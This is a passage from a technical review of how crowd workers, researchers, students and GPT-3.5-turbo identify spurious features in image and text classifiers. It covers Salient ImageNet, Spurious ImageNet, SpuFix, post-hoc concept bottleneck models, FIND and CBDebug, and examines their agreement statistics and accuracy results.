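The crowd spent 50 times as long on each feature as the researcher did, because five workers judged each feature and each judgement took ten times as long. Workers had to read about the class and type a reason, while the researcher saw ten components of the same class in a row and clicked one of two labels. The three conditions also make rejection quick, since a researcher who sees that the synthetic image plainly shows a hummingbird doesn't need to study the heatmaps. The crowd's 25,000 judgements cost about $2,500 before bonuses and Amazon's fees, so neither screening was expensive by the standards of machine-learning research.

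The difference in flag rates is harder to explain, because the teams differed in which features they showed, how they displayed them and what counted as spurious. No one has given the same features to both kinds of judge, so the difference can't be divided exactly among these causes. Some of it is due to counting. The crowd's flag rate was 3.7 times the researcher's, but the researcher saw twice as many features per class, so the crowd flagged only 1.9 times as many features per class (0.63 versus 0.34). The crowd's total also includes repeats, such as the three flagged neurons for "groom" that respond to nearly the same images.

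The longer list does not by itself explain the lower rate. In the original crowd study, workers flagged the neurons ranked fourth and fifth more often than those at the top, and Singla and Feizi concluded that a thorough search might need more than five features per class. If the researchers had simply looked further down the same ranking, they might well have flagged a larger share.

The difference in definition probably matters more. A crowd worker should flag a branch behind a bird whenever the heatmap covers the branch. The researcher also needed a synthetic image made up mostly of branches, a sign that branches alone might produce the label. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the crowd's higher count partly to this difference, and say that under the looser criterion their components would yield more flags than the neurons did. In the network the crowd screened, they point to three such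 components for "groom" alone, which show brides, ceilings with lights, and trees.

The displays reinforced the difference, since the crowd in effect judged heatmaps, while the researcher gave considerable weight to the synthetic image. The crowd's altered images started from real photographs that usually contained the class object already, so they could exaggerate a feature but not easily show whether the network would produce it without the object. The instructions also told workers to ignore these images unless the highlighted region covered more than one thing. The workers seem to have complied, since their written reasons in the original study contain the word "highlighted" (the label on the heatmaps) more than 1,200 times and "amplified" (the label on the altered images) only 29 times.

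### Testing the flags

Singla and Feizi tested the crowd's flags by adding random noise to the region a heatmap marks and measuring how much accuracy fell. They used ordinary classifiers, not the robust one whose neurons the workers had judged. For "drake" (a male duck), an ordinary ResNet-50 was right on 95.4% of images. Noise over any flagged region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a flag, noise over at least one flagged feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise over at least one core feature.

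Adding noise over one flagged feature lowered accuracy by 46 points for "wok" but by only 1.5 points for "bullet train", so a crowd flag is weak evidence that a particular classifier depends on the feature. Singla and colleagues point out that the noise test is also imperfect, because the regions marked as spurious and core can overlap, and noise meant for the background may then damage the object too.

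To test their flags, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered more photographs like those of feeders without hummingbirds. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the contribution *c*ₗ of a flagged component. They kept top-ranked images only if two people agreed that the feature was present and the object absent, and at least two of four classifiers still predicted the class. They named the resulting dataset *Spurious ImageNet*. It has 75 images for each of 100 flagged features, with one feature per class.

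The dataset shows that these features can trigger the wrong label in ordinary photographs, including in networks other than the robust one in which the researcher found them. It does not give an error rate for the researcher's flags, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected both the 100 features and the photographs. They also did not run the same search on components that the researcher had not flagged, so the test cannot reveal spurious features that the researcher missed.

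A smaller test is more informative on this point. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of feeders, canalside buildings and US flags, without using a model to choose them. The robust network labelled 6 of the feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the buildings "gondola" and 7 of the flags "flagpole". The total of 21 out of 30 is strong evidence that these three features are spurious, though they were presumably among the clearest cases.

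The search also showed that a judge can correctly flag a component but describe it incompletely. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages for the "bird feeder" component, many of the photographs they found showed red flowers. Parts of hummingbird feeders imitate flowers, so the component responds to both, and OpenImages has few pictures of these feeders. Someone who relied on the label and checked the training data only for feeders would miss the flowers.

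To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues measured how well each one's predicted probability for a class separates real test images of that class from the Spurious ImageNet photographs. A score of 1 means that every real image gets a higher probability than every spurious one, and 0.5 means that the probabilities do not separate them. Averaged over the 100 classes, the robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network, scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Some of the spurious features, including flags and bird feeders, have their own classes in the larger version, so a network trained on it is trained to distinguish them from flagpoles and hummingbirds.

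A classifier can score highly and still fail badly, because the score depends only on the ranking of the probabilities. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 on "quill" but still labelled over 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. One classifier labelled all 75 photographs of hockey players and the rink as "puck", although none of them shows a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues suspect that it never learned what a puck looks like, since the puck is tiny or invisible in many training images.

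They then used the flags to repair the classifiers. Their method, *SpuFix*, removes the positive contributions of the flagged components from the class score:

new score = old score − sum of max(*c*ₗ, 0) over the flagged components

This needs no retraining. On the robust ResNet-50, it raised the average score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763, improving 95 of the 100 classes, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. To use the same flags on another network, Neuhaus and colleagues found the direction in its activations that varies most closely with each flagged component. The gains on other networks were smaller. The score of a ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet rose from 0.803 to 0.819, with no change in accuracy.

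Some improvement was to be expected, because *c*ₗ was used both to choose the photographs and to make the repair. The 30 photographs gathered without a model are a fairer test, and SpuFix reduced the wrong labels on those from 21 to 7. It corrected all seven errors on flags, but the model still labelled three feeders as hummingbirds.

### What the crowd screening missed

The crowd workers identified no spurious feature for "hummingbird" because none of the five neurons they saw for the class isolated the feeder. All five responded to similar images. Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components for the crowd study's network and found more varied groups of images, including the feeder. That network, too, misclassified photographs of feeders without birds as hummingbirds.

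There are other cases like the feeder. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the crowd's labels include no spurious feature. One of these classes is "freight car", which the researchers found a model could predict from graffiti alone. The crowd study's instructions used graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the main object. Singla and Feizi evidently knew to look for graffiti, but their screening still didn't flag it. In the other 54 classes, the crowd may have flagged a different feature from the one the researchers found.

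Of the researchers' 233 flagged classes, at least 46 have no flag from the crowd, so the two screenings share at most 187 classes. The crowd therefore also flagged at least 170 classes in which the researchers flagged nothing. If each class counts as one yes-or-no decision, kappa between the screenings is at most 0.49. It would be about 0.20 if the researchers' other 133 flagged classes divided in the same way as the 100 in the dataset. Because the teams used different features and definitions, these figures don't measure how well two judges agree. Still, an engineer's list of suspect classes would depend heavily on which screening they relied on.

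Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, showed how much a short list of features can leave out. A robust ResNet-50 classified 61% of ImageNet images correctly using all its features, but only 29% using just the ten with the largest weights for each class. They also fitted a *sparse* final layer, in which each class draws on only 20 to 30 features. Mechanical Turk workers saw five features of an unnamed class and guessed which of three images the model would match to it most strongly. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected by chance. These workers were predicting the model's behaviour, not looking for spurious features, and their five features were chosen at random. Still, the Salient ImageNet workers also saw five features from an ordinary final layer, and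 five is probably too few to represent what the network uses. Wong and colleagues also had workers look for spurious features by naming what a set of images had in common. Singla and Feizi object that those workers saw no highlighting, and that a set of images may have several things in common.

### The case for the looser criterion

A strict definition makes the researchers' flags easier to verify, but it covers only one kind of error. The photographs in Spurious ImageNet show how a classifier responds when the feature appears without the object. A classifier can also fail when the object appears without its usual surroundings, for example by not recognising a cow on a beach because there is no grass. Grass alone might never produce the label "cow", so the strict criterion could miss this feature. The crowd's criterion would cover it, provided one of the five neurons responded to grass.

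Features that don't trigger a label on their own can also contribute to errors in combination with others. Singla and colleagues compared images that the robust ResNet-50 correctly assigned to a class with those it wrongly assigned to the same class. In 84 of 324 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher activations on the spurious features and lower activations on the core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. The model labeled one fireboat an airship, apparently because of what looked like a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features seemed to help. For example, a flame can reveal a matchstick that is mostly outside the picture. Singla and colleagues conclude that removing every spurious feature could have unintended consequences.

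Flagging generously also makes practical sense when testing takes little effort. Researchers can correct a false flag by testing the feature on real photographs before anyone removes it, whereas a missed feature usually gets no further attention. This argument is weaker when an engineer plans to delete every flagged feature without testing it, since the engineer would then remove some features that do little harm and a few that help.

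The looser criterion also suited Singla and colleagues because they wanted to use the labels to train a classifier that relies on the object itself. They used the heatmaps of the core features to locate the object, and during training they added noise everywhere else and penalised the network for being sensitive to those regions. Accuracy on images with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall.

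This method depends on the features that the crowd did not flag. If workers see a spurious feature but don't flag it, the training procedure treats its region as part of the object and adds no noise there. The procedure does add noise to the region of a spurious feature that workers never saw, unless a core heatmap happens to cover it. The feeder that no worker saw may therefore have done less harm in this method than a branch that three of five workers mistook for part of a bird.

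### An automatic method compared with the crowd's labels

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, tried to replace the workers with a program. For each feature, the program adjusts the prompt of an image generator until its pictures strongly activate both the feature and the class. A second network then looks for the class object in ten of these pictures. If the object takes up too small a share of the pixels, the program labels the feature spurious.

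Pennisi and colleagues compared the program's decisions with the crowd's labels on 90 classes, 15 for each number of flagged features from zero to five. For living things, the program matched the crowd on more than 80% of features in classes where the crowd had flagged none or all of the features. For inanimate objects, agreement in these classes was also high. In classes with one to four flagged features, agreement fell to about 50%.

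That 50% agreement is no better than chance. The crowd had flagged exactly half of the 300 features in the mixed classes, so chance agreement is 50% however many the program flagged, and kappa is about 0. The program could distinguish classes whose features are all spurious from classes whose features are all core, but within a mixed class it could not pick out the features the crowd had flagged.

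Pennisi and colleagues blame the crowd's labels, arguing that heatmaps often cover several things at once and so mislead the people judging them. They asked 100 master's and doctoral students in computer science to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely different images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. The program's pictures averaged 3.08, and the altered photographs from the crowd study averaged 2.40. These ratings are a reason to prefer the program's pictures as a display, but they don't show that the crowd was wrong, because the students did not reassess whether the features were spurious.

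The program's design may be at fault instead. It generates pictures that activate the class as well as the feature, so the pictures for all five features of a class may look alike. A program with that weakness would do well on classes where the five labels are the same and poorly where they differ, which is the pattern Pennisi and colleagues found. The workers' individual votes could help decide between the two explanations. The labels are probably the problem if the program's answers differ from the crowd's mostly on features where the vote was 3–2, but the program is probably at fault if they differ just as often where the vote was 5–0.

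## People switching off features in image and text classifiers

Two early studies, like the one behind SpuFix, removed the features people had flagged and checked whether the model then made fewer mistakes. In one, machine-learning practitioners edited image classifiers, and in the other, crowd workers edited text classifiers. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers who repeated the image study got a different result and the text classifiers had only 30 features each. The studies still help in judging how far a gain in accuracy is evidence that the flagged features were spurious.

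### Deleting a word from an image classifier

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned networks that were already trained into concept bottleneck models. For the version they gave to people, they used CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and phrases into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture and a matching phrase end up close together. The phrase "whiskers" therefore picks out a direction among the activations that CLIP produces for photographs, and nobody has to label photographs with whiskers in them. If *a* is the activation vector for an image and *t*ᵢ is the vector for phrase *i*, the image's score for that concept is

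*s*ᵢ = (*a* · *t*ᵢ) / |*t*ᵢ|²

The phrases came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, which lists things such as the parts, properties and materials of each class.

Training pushes many of the concepts' weights in the class score to zero. To *prune* a concept from a class, the researchers set its weight *w*ᵢ to zero, which changes the class score for an image by −*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. This requires no retraining or new data. Participants could prune only concepts with positive weights, so pruning raises the class score only where *s*ᵢ is negative. For example, if every keyboard in the training images had a cat on it, the model may give a keyboard without a cat a lower keyboard score, and pruning the cat concept removes that penalty.

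Before involving other people, Yuksekgonul and colleagues pruned concepts they knew to be spurious. They built ten scenarios from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else they show, and derived the concept directions from labelled example images instead of phrases. In one scenario, every table in the training images appeared with a dog, while the tables in the test images appeared with cats. Pruning the spurious concept raised average accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 68.6%. Accuracy reached 75.0% when the researchers also enlarged the remaining weights to keep the total the same, and 85.9% with *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on images from the new setting.

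Even when the flags were correct by construction, pruning alone raised accuracy by only three points. In three of the ten scenarios, it lowered accuracy by one or two test images.

### Thirty volunteers and nine scenarios

For the user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers who were machine-learning practitioners or researchers. Each volunteer edited nine models that sorted photographs into five classes. For each model, the training images of one class deliberately included an object that was missing from the test images: dogs or cats with beds, cats with keyboards or couches, lamps with paintings, clocks with pillows, fireplaces with televisions, tomatoes with forks, and snow with cars.

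The participants did not know about the companions. They saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and were told to remove concepts that might stop the model from generalising. They learned how their edits had affected accuracy only after finishing all nine scenarios. On average, they removed 3.65 of the ten concepts per scenario and took 34.3 seconds.

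| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | −1.6 |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9% | +9.9 |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | +12.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | +20.4 |

Random pruning removed the same number of the ten concepts as the participant had, but picked them at random. Participants did better on average than random pruning in all nine scenarios, which is good evidence that their choices were better than chance. All 30 participants improved accuracy when averaged over the scenarios, 26 improved it in at least six, and 8 improved it in all nine. Accuracy over all five classes rose by only about 1.9 points, roughly what a 9.9-point gain on one class would produce if the other four stayed the same.

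The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7% on keyboards but only from 58.0% to 60.7% on paintings. Treating the nine scenarios as a sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 percentage points for the average gain. Each class had only 50 test images, and every participant's edits were tested on the same 50.

Greedy pruning is a program that tries removing each of the ten concepts, keeps the removal that most improves accuracy in the new setting, and repeats until it has removed as many concepts as the participant did. Its accuracy gain is roughly the most anyone could have achieved by pruning that many concepts, though choosing one concept at a time can miss a better combination. Participants did better than greedy pruning in three scenarios, including cars without snow (77.7% against 73.7%).

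Greedy pruning uses the test results, which the participants did not see, and does not take into account what the concepts mean, so it should not be treated as a simulated expert. It would prune "keys" from the keyboard class if that corrected two of the 50 images. The concepts it removes are therefore not necessarily the spurious ones, and the 2.1 points by which the participants fell short of it do not measure how many mistakes they made.

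Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid model, which adds a second predictor that works directly from the activations to recover information the concepts leave out. Participants' edits improved the hybrid model by 9.4 points, compared with 12.4 for greedy pruning. Pruning concepts gives less control over a hybrid model because the second predictor can still use a pruned concept.

The researchers did not report which concepts the participants removed or whether they agreed, although all 30 people judged the same 90 concepts, and those 2,700 decisions would have been enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa. There is some indirect evidence that they disagreed. If they had all removed the same concepts, their edited models would have been identical, but in the keyboard scenario the standard error across participants was 2.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11.5 points between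 models.

### A replication with the opposite result

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments and ran their own user study in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They concluded that the original claims about accuracy and not needing labelled concepts generally held, but that the claim about editing did not. Pruning a known spurious concept changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. In their user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% with people's edits, 74.1% with random pruning and 74.7% with greedy pruning. Participants took 36.6 seconds, almost the same as in the original study.

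People's choices gave slightly lower accuracy than random pruning. But the experiment can't distinguish good judges from bad ones, because even the best available choices gave nearly the same accuracy as random ones. Greedy pruning, which is designed to find helpful removals, also lost 7.5 points and beat random pruning by only 0.6, compared with 13.6 in the original study.

The reason the models behaved so differently is unclear. Midavaine and colleagues mention that the original paper lacked details and code. The accuracy of their unedited models (82.2%) is also much closer to the original average over all five classes (80.3%) than to the average for the affected class (62.0%), so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues now recommend the replication on the home page of their code, calling it "a very detailed study".

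Other work gives reasons to be careful with this kind of edit. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated a study of a related model and found that many neurons did not seem to match their assigned concept names. Enouen and Galhotra, who later had students debug models of the same family, retrain the model after removing features instead of only pruning it.

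### Word clouds for a text classifier

The first attempts to let people repair text classifiers focused on words. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a 2016 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers looked at explanations of ten predictions and picked out words that the classifier should not use. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) instead asked workers about the model's features, so one decision could affect every prediction.

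Their main classifiers were convolutional networks with 30 features. Each feature is a filter that scans a text two, three or four words at a time and keeps only its strongest response. To show what a filter had learned, the researchers collected the phrase that produced its strongest response in each training text and drew these phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

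Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each word cloud and said which class it suggested, if any. They did not have to decide whether the feature was spurious. The researchers compared the workers' answer with the class that the model's weights supported, and disabled the feature if the two did not match. A feature could therefore be disabled because it seemed irrelevant or because the model was using it for the wrong class. To disable a feature, the researchers set all of its weights to zero. They then retrained the final layer on the original data.

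### Whether the ratings predicted usefulness

The first experiment tested whether people could tell good features from bad ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 100 product reviews from Amazon, so that some features would be useful and others would reflect chance patterns in a small sample. For Yelp, the workers rated each cloud on a five-point scale from positive to negative. Each rating gave the feature a score from −2 to 2, depending on how well it matched the model's use of the feature, and the researchers averaged the ten scores. For Amazon, the workers chose one of four product categories or "none", and the score depended on the model's weight for the chosen category.

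The researchers then sorted the 30 features by score and disabled them in groups of ten. The table gives macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1. It also covers a second type of network, the LSTM, which reads a text word by word. Each LSTM feature needed two clouds. Each figure is an average over three models trained from different random starting points.

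| Features disabled | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, Amazon | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Ten with the highest scores | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Ten with the lowest scores | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |

In the convolutional networks, disabling the features that workers rated highly reduced performance the most, while disabling the low-rated ones reduced it little or not at all. The workers could evidently recognise useful features from the word clouds. It is less clear whether disabling the lowest-rated features improves performance, since the gain on Yelp was only 0.011, which is smaller than the differences between the three models.

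The ratings were much less informative for the LSTM on Yelp, where disabling the ten highest-rated features barely lowered the score. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds described the LSTM features badly. They also point out that these features duplicate one another a good deal, since the Yelp score was still 0.763 with both the highest-rated and the middle group disabled.

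### Gender bias

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether disabling features could make a classifier less biased. One task was to decide from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the other was to recognise abusive messages. The workers chose one of the two classes or "it could be either", and a majority vote settled the answer. The researchers told them not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class.

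The researchers measured bias separately for false positives and false negatives. For each, they calculated how far the error rates on texts mentioning men and on texts mentioning women were from the overall rate, then added the two differences. A value of 0 would mean that both rates matched the overall rate.

| Classifier | Features disabled, of 30 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
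|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd's vote | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive messages, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive messages, crowd's vote | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive messages, one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd's vote reduced bias in the biography classifier but increased it in the abuse classifier. Many features in both classifiers had learned phrases that mixed gender with real evidence, such as "his surgical expertise" and "these girls are terrible". The workers had to say which class a word cloud suggested, and "surgeon" is a reasonable answer for the first phrase, so the feature stayed on.

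Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had a single annotator, whose background they do not give, disable every feature whose main phrases contained gendered words, regardless of what else the phrases contained. This reduced both gaps for both classifiers but lowered macro F1 by four points for abusive messages. The annotator did better because the instructions were different, so the result is little evidence of whether one careful person judges better than ten crowd workers. No rule for disabling individual features can fully solve the problem when one feature detects both a core pattern and a spurious one. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers later applied to text models, are meant to separate such mixtures.

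### New kinds of text

The third experiment tested the classifiers on texts unlike those they had learned from. One classifier distinguished Christian from atheist posts in old internet newsgroups and had learned to rely on the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider. The crowd voted to disable an average of 14.3 of its 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects, where the names did not help.

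Another classifier labelled clothing reviews as positive or negative. The crowd disabled six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews from parents. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products. The gains were small because most of this classifier's features were already relevant to the task.

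### How the workers' disagreement was handled

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report no agreement statistic for these experiments. One Yelp word cloud in their paper averaged 2.0, so all ten workers must have given it the top rating. Another averaged 1.2, apparently because some workers noticed the word "delicious", and a third averaged −0.7 because some workers read it as positive when the model used it as negative evidence. An average near zero can mean either that all ten workers saw nothing relevant or that two groups saw opposite things.

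The majority vote also hides disagreement. A feature was kept only if the vote favoured the class that the model used it for. If that required more than half of the votes, the crowd would disable a surgeon feature that received five votes for "surgeon", three for "nurse" and two for "either", even though only two workers had called it uninformative. Such splits may partly explain why the crowd disabled between 20% and 48% of the features, while the ImageNet workers flagged 12.6%.

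### What an improvement in accuracy says about the flags

If accuracy rises after people remove features, at least some of those features were hurting the model, but most of the people's flags could still be wrong. Suppose a keyboard classifier relies on "fur", and three of its other concepts are core but have weights close to zero. If one judge removes only "fur" and another removes "fur" and the three core concepts, their models will be almost equally accurate, even though three of the second judge's four flags are wrong and the flag overlap between the two judges is only 0.25.

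A mistaken removal is less likely to go unnoticed when people see the ten concepts with the largest weights, as in the study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but it still can. A concept with a large weight has almost no effect on images where its score is near zero, and another feature may duplicate the one removed. Retraining the final layer, as in FIND, makes mistakes even harder to notice because the remaining features can compensate. Participants in the image study removed more than a third of the concepts they saw, and their average gain of 9.9 points could have occurred even if many of those removals were unnecessary.

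The gain also doesn't show that people found the shortcut. In the image study, the phrases came from facts about the five classes, and the object planted as a shortcut was never one of those classes. The keyboard model, for example, distinguished keyboards from beaches, buses, airplanes and birds, so "cat" may not have been among the phrases. Participants could still have helped by removing a related concept, such as animals.

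Switching off a feature that people correctly flagged as spurious can also lower test accuracy. The newsgroup classifier lost accuracy on the newsgroups because the names did predict the answer there, and anyone who looked only at that result would have concluded that the workers were wrong. As with worst-group accuracy, a fair test requires at least a guess about what the shortcut is.

Comparing people's choices with random removals is a useful check, and FIND is weaker for omitting it from its experiments on bias and on new kinds of text. The image study did compare people with random pruning, but it matched only the number of concepts removed, not their weights. Random pruning will sometimes remove the most important core concept, so a cautious person could do better than random just by keeping the obviously relevant concepts. A stricter test would remove each flagged feature separately,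 do the same for unflagged features with similar weights, and report each change in accuracy.

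## Six students debugging concept bottleneck models

Enouen and Galhotra's paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is the first study described here to report how often its judges agreed on which features to remove. They also gave part of the same task to a language model. They write about domain experts, but their six participants were graduate students in computer science. Their repair method, *CBDebug*, removes the concepts a judge has flagged and then retrains the model in a way meant to stop it from finding substitutes.

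### Two kinds of concept

Each student judged four classifiers, one for each combination of two datasets and two kinds of concept bottleneck model. The datasets were Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift with 2,738 training photographs of cats and dogs, in which the shortcut is the setting (indoors or outdoors).

The first kind of model, PIP-Net, uses image patches as concepts. The network learns to group similar-looking patches during training, then classifies an image by which groups it contains. It learned roughly 100 to 200 concepts. For each one, the student saw the ten training patches that activated it most strongly and could open three full images with the patch marked.

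The second kind was Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc concept bottleneck model, in which CLIP scores each image against words and phrases. For Waterbirds, Enouen and Galhotra combined a general list of textures, materials, scenes and household objects with several hundred descriptions of birds from CUB, the collection of labelled photographs that also supplied the birds for Waterbirds. They added the bird descriptions because a classifier with only the general list might have learned only spurious concepts, and the students would then have deleted all of them. After training, only about 10 to 30 concepts still affected the prediction. The students saw these as a list of words, without images.

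Enouen and Galhotra trained each of the four combinations three times from different random starting points, and two students judged each trained model. Each agreement figure is therefore an average over three pairs of students, and every pair saw a different set of concepts. The students were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers collected no information about them, so it is unknown whether any of them knew much about birds or had studied concept bottleneck models before. The paper describes the work as brief but does not report how long it took.

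The instructions began with the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. For patches, the researchers asked the students to mark concepts "that do not focus on the correct object". For words, the researchers said they had added some potentially spurious candidates to the list, and asked the students to mark any words that "seem irrelevant or non-causal for the prediction".

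### What the agreement figures could mean

Average agreement on patches was 97.9% for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on words only 51.4% and 44.8%. Enouen and Galhotra do not say how they calculated these percentages. They could be raw agreement or flag overlap, and the choice makes a large difference.

The high figures for patches may not mean much if they are raw agreement, because two judges who each flag 5% of the concepts at random would agree on 90.5% of them. If the students flagged 5% of the Waterbirds patches, 97.9% agreement would correspond to a respectable kappa of 0.78. But if they flagged 10% of the MetaShift patches, they would have agreed on 82.0% by chance, and the reported 82.4% would be no better than guessing.

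The figures for words would be even odder. Any two judges with the same flag rate agree by chance at least half the time. Enouen and Galhotra say that the students removed around the same number of words, so 51.4% would be roughly chance level and 44.8% slightly below it. Chance agreement could be lower for a particular pair if one student flagged most of the list and the other flagged very little. The paper charts the number of flags but does not give the values in its text.

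If the percentages measure flag overlap, the students agreed on words more often than chance would predict. Suppose two students each flag 9 of 20 words and have 6 in common. Their overlap is 50% (6 of the 12 words either flagged), their raw agreement is 70% and their kappa is 0.39. Under the same reading, agreement on Waterbirds patches would be close to perfect. The figure would be 97.9% if one pair shared 15 of the 16 concepts either student had flagged, and the two students within each of the other two pairs made identical choices.

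| Task | Reported agreement | If raw agreement: highest kappa possible with equal flag rates | If flag overlap: approximate positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, Waterbirds | 97.9% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Patches, MetaShift | 82.4% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Words, Waterbirds | 51.4% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Words, MetaShift | 44.8% | −0.10 | 0.62 |

Flag overlap seems the more likely reading, because there is no obvious reason for graduate students to agree less often than chance about words like "forest" and "beach". On that reading, if an engineer deleted every word one student flagged, the other student would have wanted to keep about a third of them.

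### Why the students agreed less about words

The same six people judged both patches and words, so the gap cannot be due to one group being more careful or better trained. The remaining explanations are differences in the length of the lists, the displays and the instructions.

Length is the easiest to rule out as a source of confusion. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, warns that complex explanations can overwhelm people, which would predict less agreement on 150 patches than on 20 words. The students showed the opposite pattern. Chance doesn't explain the gap either if the figures are flag overlap. Students who each flagged 8 of 20 words at random would have an overlap of about 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for students who each flagged 15 of 150 patches, so correcting for chance would make the gap wider. (If the figures are raw agreement, rare flags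 could account for much of the high agreement on patches.)

A short list makes the figures noisier. If two students flag 12 words between them, one changed decision can move their overlap by 8 percentage points. With three pairs per figure, the 7-point difference between the two word tasks is probably noise, but the gaps of 38 and 47 points between patches and words are probably too large to be noise.

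The patches show the student what a concept responds to, and this works best when each concept responds to one thing. In the composite pictures of Waterbirds, a patch of bamboo is easy to recognize. Enouen and Galhotra note that PIP-Net separated its concepts less cleanly on MetaShift, which uses photographs of real scenes. Agreement was about 15 points lower on MetaShift than on Waterbirds, even though the students, display and instructions were the same.

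Students also had an easier question to answer about patches than about words. It is usually obvious whether a patch lies on the bird. It is harder to decide whether "lake" is irrelevant or non-causal for recognising a waterbird, since waterbirds do live on lakes, and a student could defend keeping the word for the same reason that someone might keep the feeder in the hummingbird pictures. The dog classifier's five most important words were "floppy ears", "wide muzzle", "short snout", "narrow muzzle" and "long snout", which are all parts of a dog, so a student asked about location would keep them. A student asked about relevance might flag both "short snout" and "long snout", because opposite traits can't help much in deciding whether the animal is a dog. One of the cat classifier's top five words was "mouse", which could mean the animal or the computer accessory.

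Without images, the students also had no way to check what a concept's score measured. One landbird concept, "tree-clinging-like body", describes a bird's shape in CUB, but CLIP compares the whole phrase with the whole picture, so trees in the background may raise the score. One student might read the concept as anatomy while another might flag it because of the word "tree". Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that researchers have not rigorously tested whether such concepts correspond to what the network represents. They propose measuring whether a concept is present in the image and whether its score comes from the right place, either of which would have helped the students judge this concept.

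Images would not have settled every case. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares annotators' labels for individual photographs with CUB's species-level labels. The two match for only about 82–84% of image–concept pairs, even after excluding labels the annotators were unsure of. They match less often for hard-to-see details such as tail shape than for overall colour or size. A student checking photographs to see what "notched tail" measures could have the same difficulty.

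The vaguer question and the missing images both seem likely to have lowered agreement, but their effects can't be separated because the students saw images and answered a question about location for every patch, but saw no images and answered a question about relevance for every word. Asking whether each word names a part of the animal, still without images, would separate the two with little extra work. If agreement rose to the level seen for patches, the wording of the question was the problem.

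### GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, judge the word lists. It labeled each word "spurious" or "not spurious" and gave a brief reason. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero so that it would give the same answer each time. They did not automate the judging of patches, which would have required a model that can process images.

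On average, it flagged more words than the students did, but its instructions were different. Its prompt defined a spurious concept by two conditions, without specifying whether both had to hold: the concept is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object, and it may correlate with the label because of dataset bias without being causally related to what the object is. The students had no such definition, only the wolf example, the phrase "irrelevant or non-causal", and the warning that some of the words were planted.

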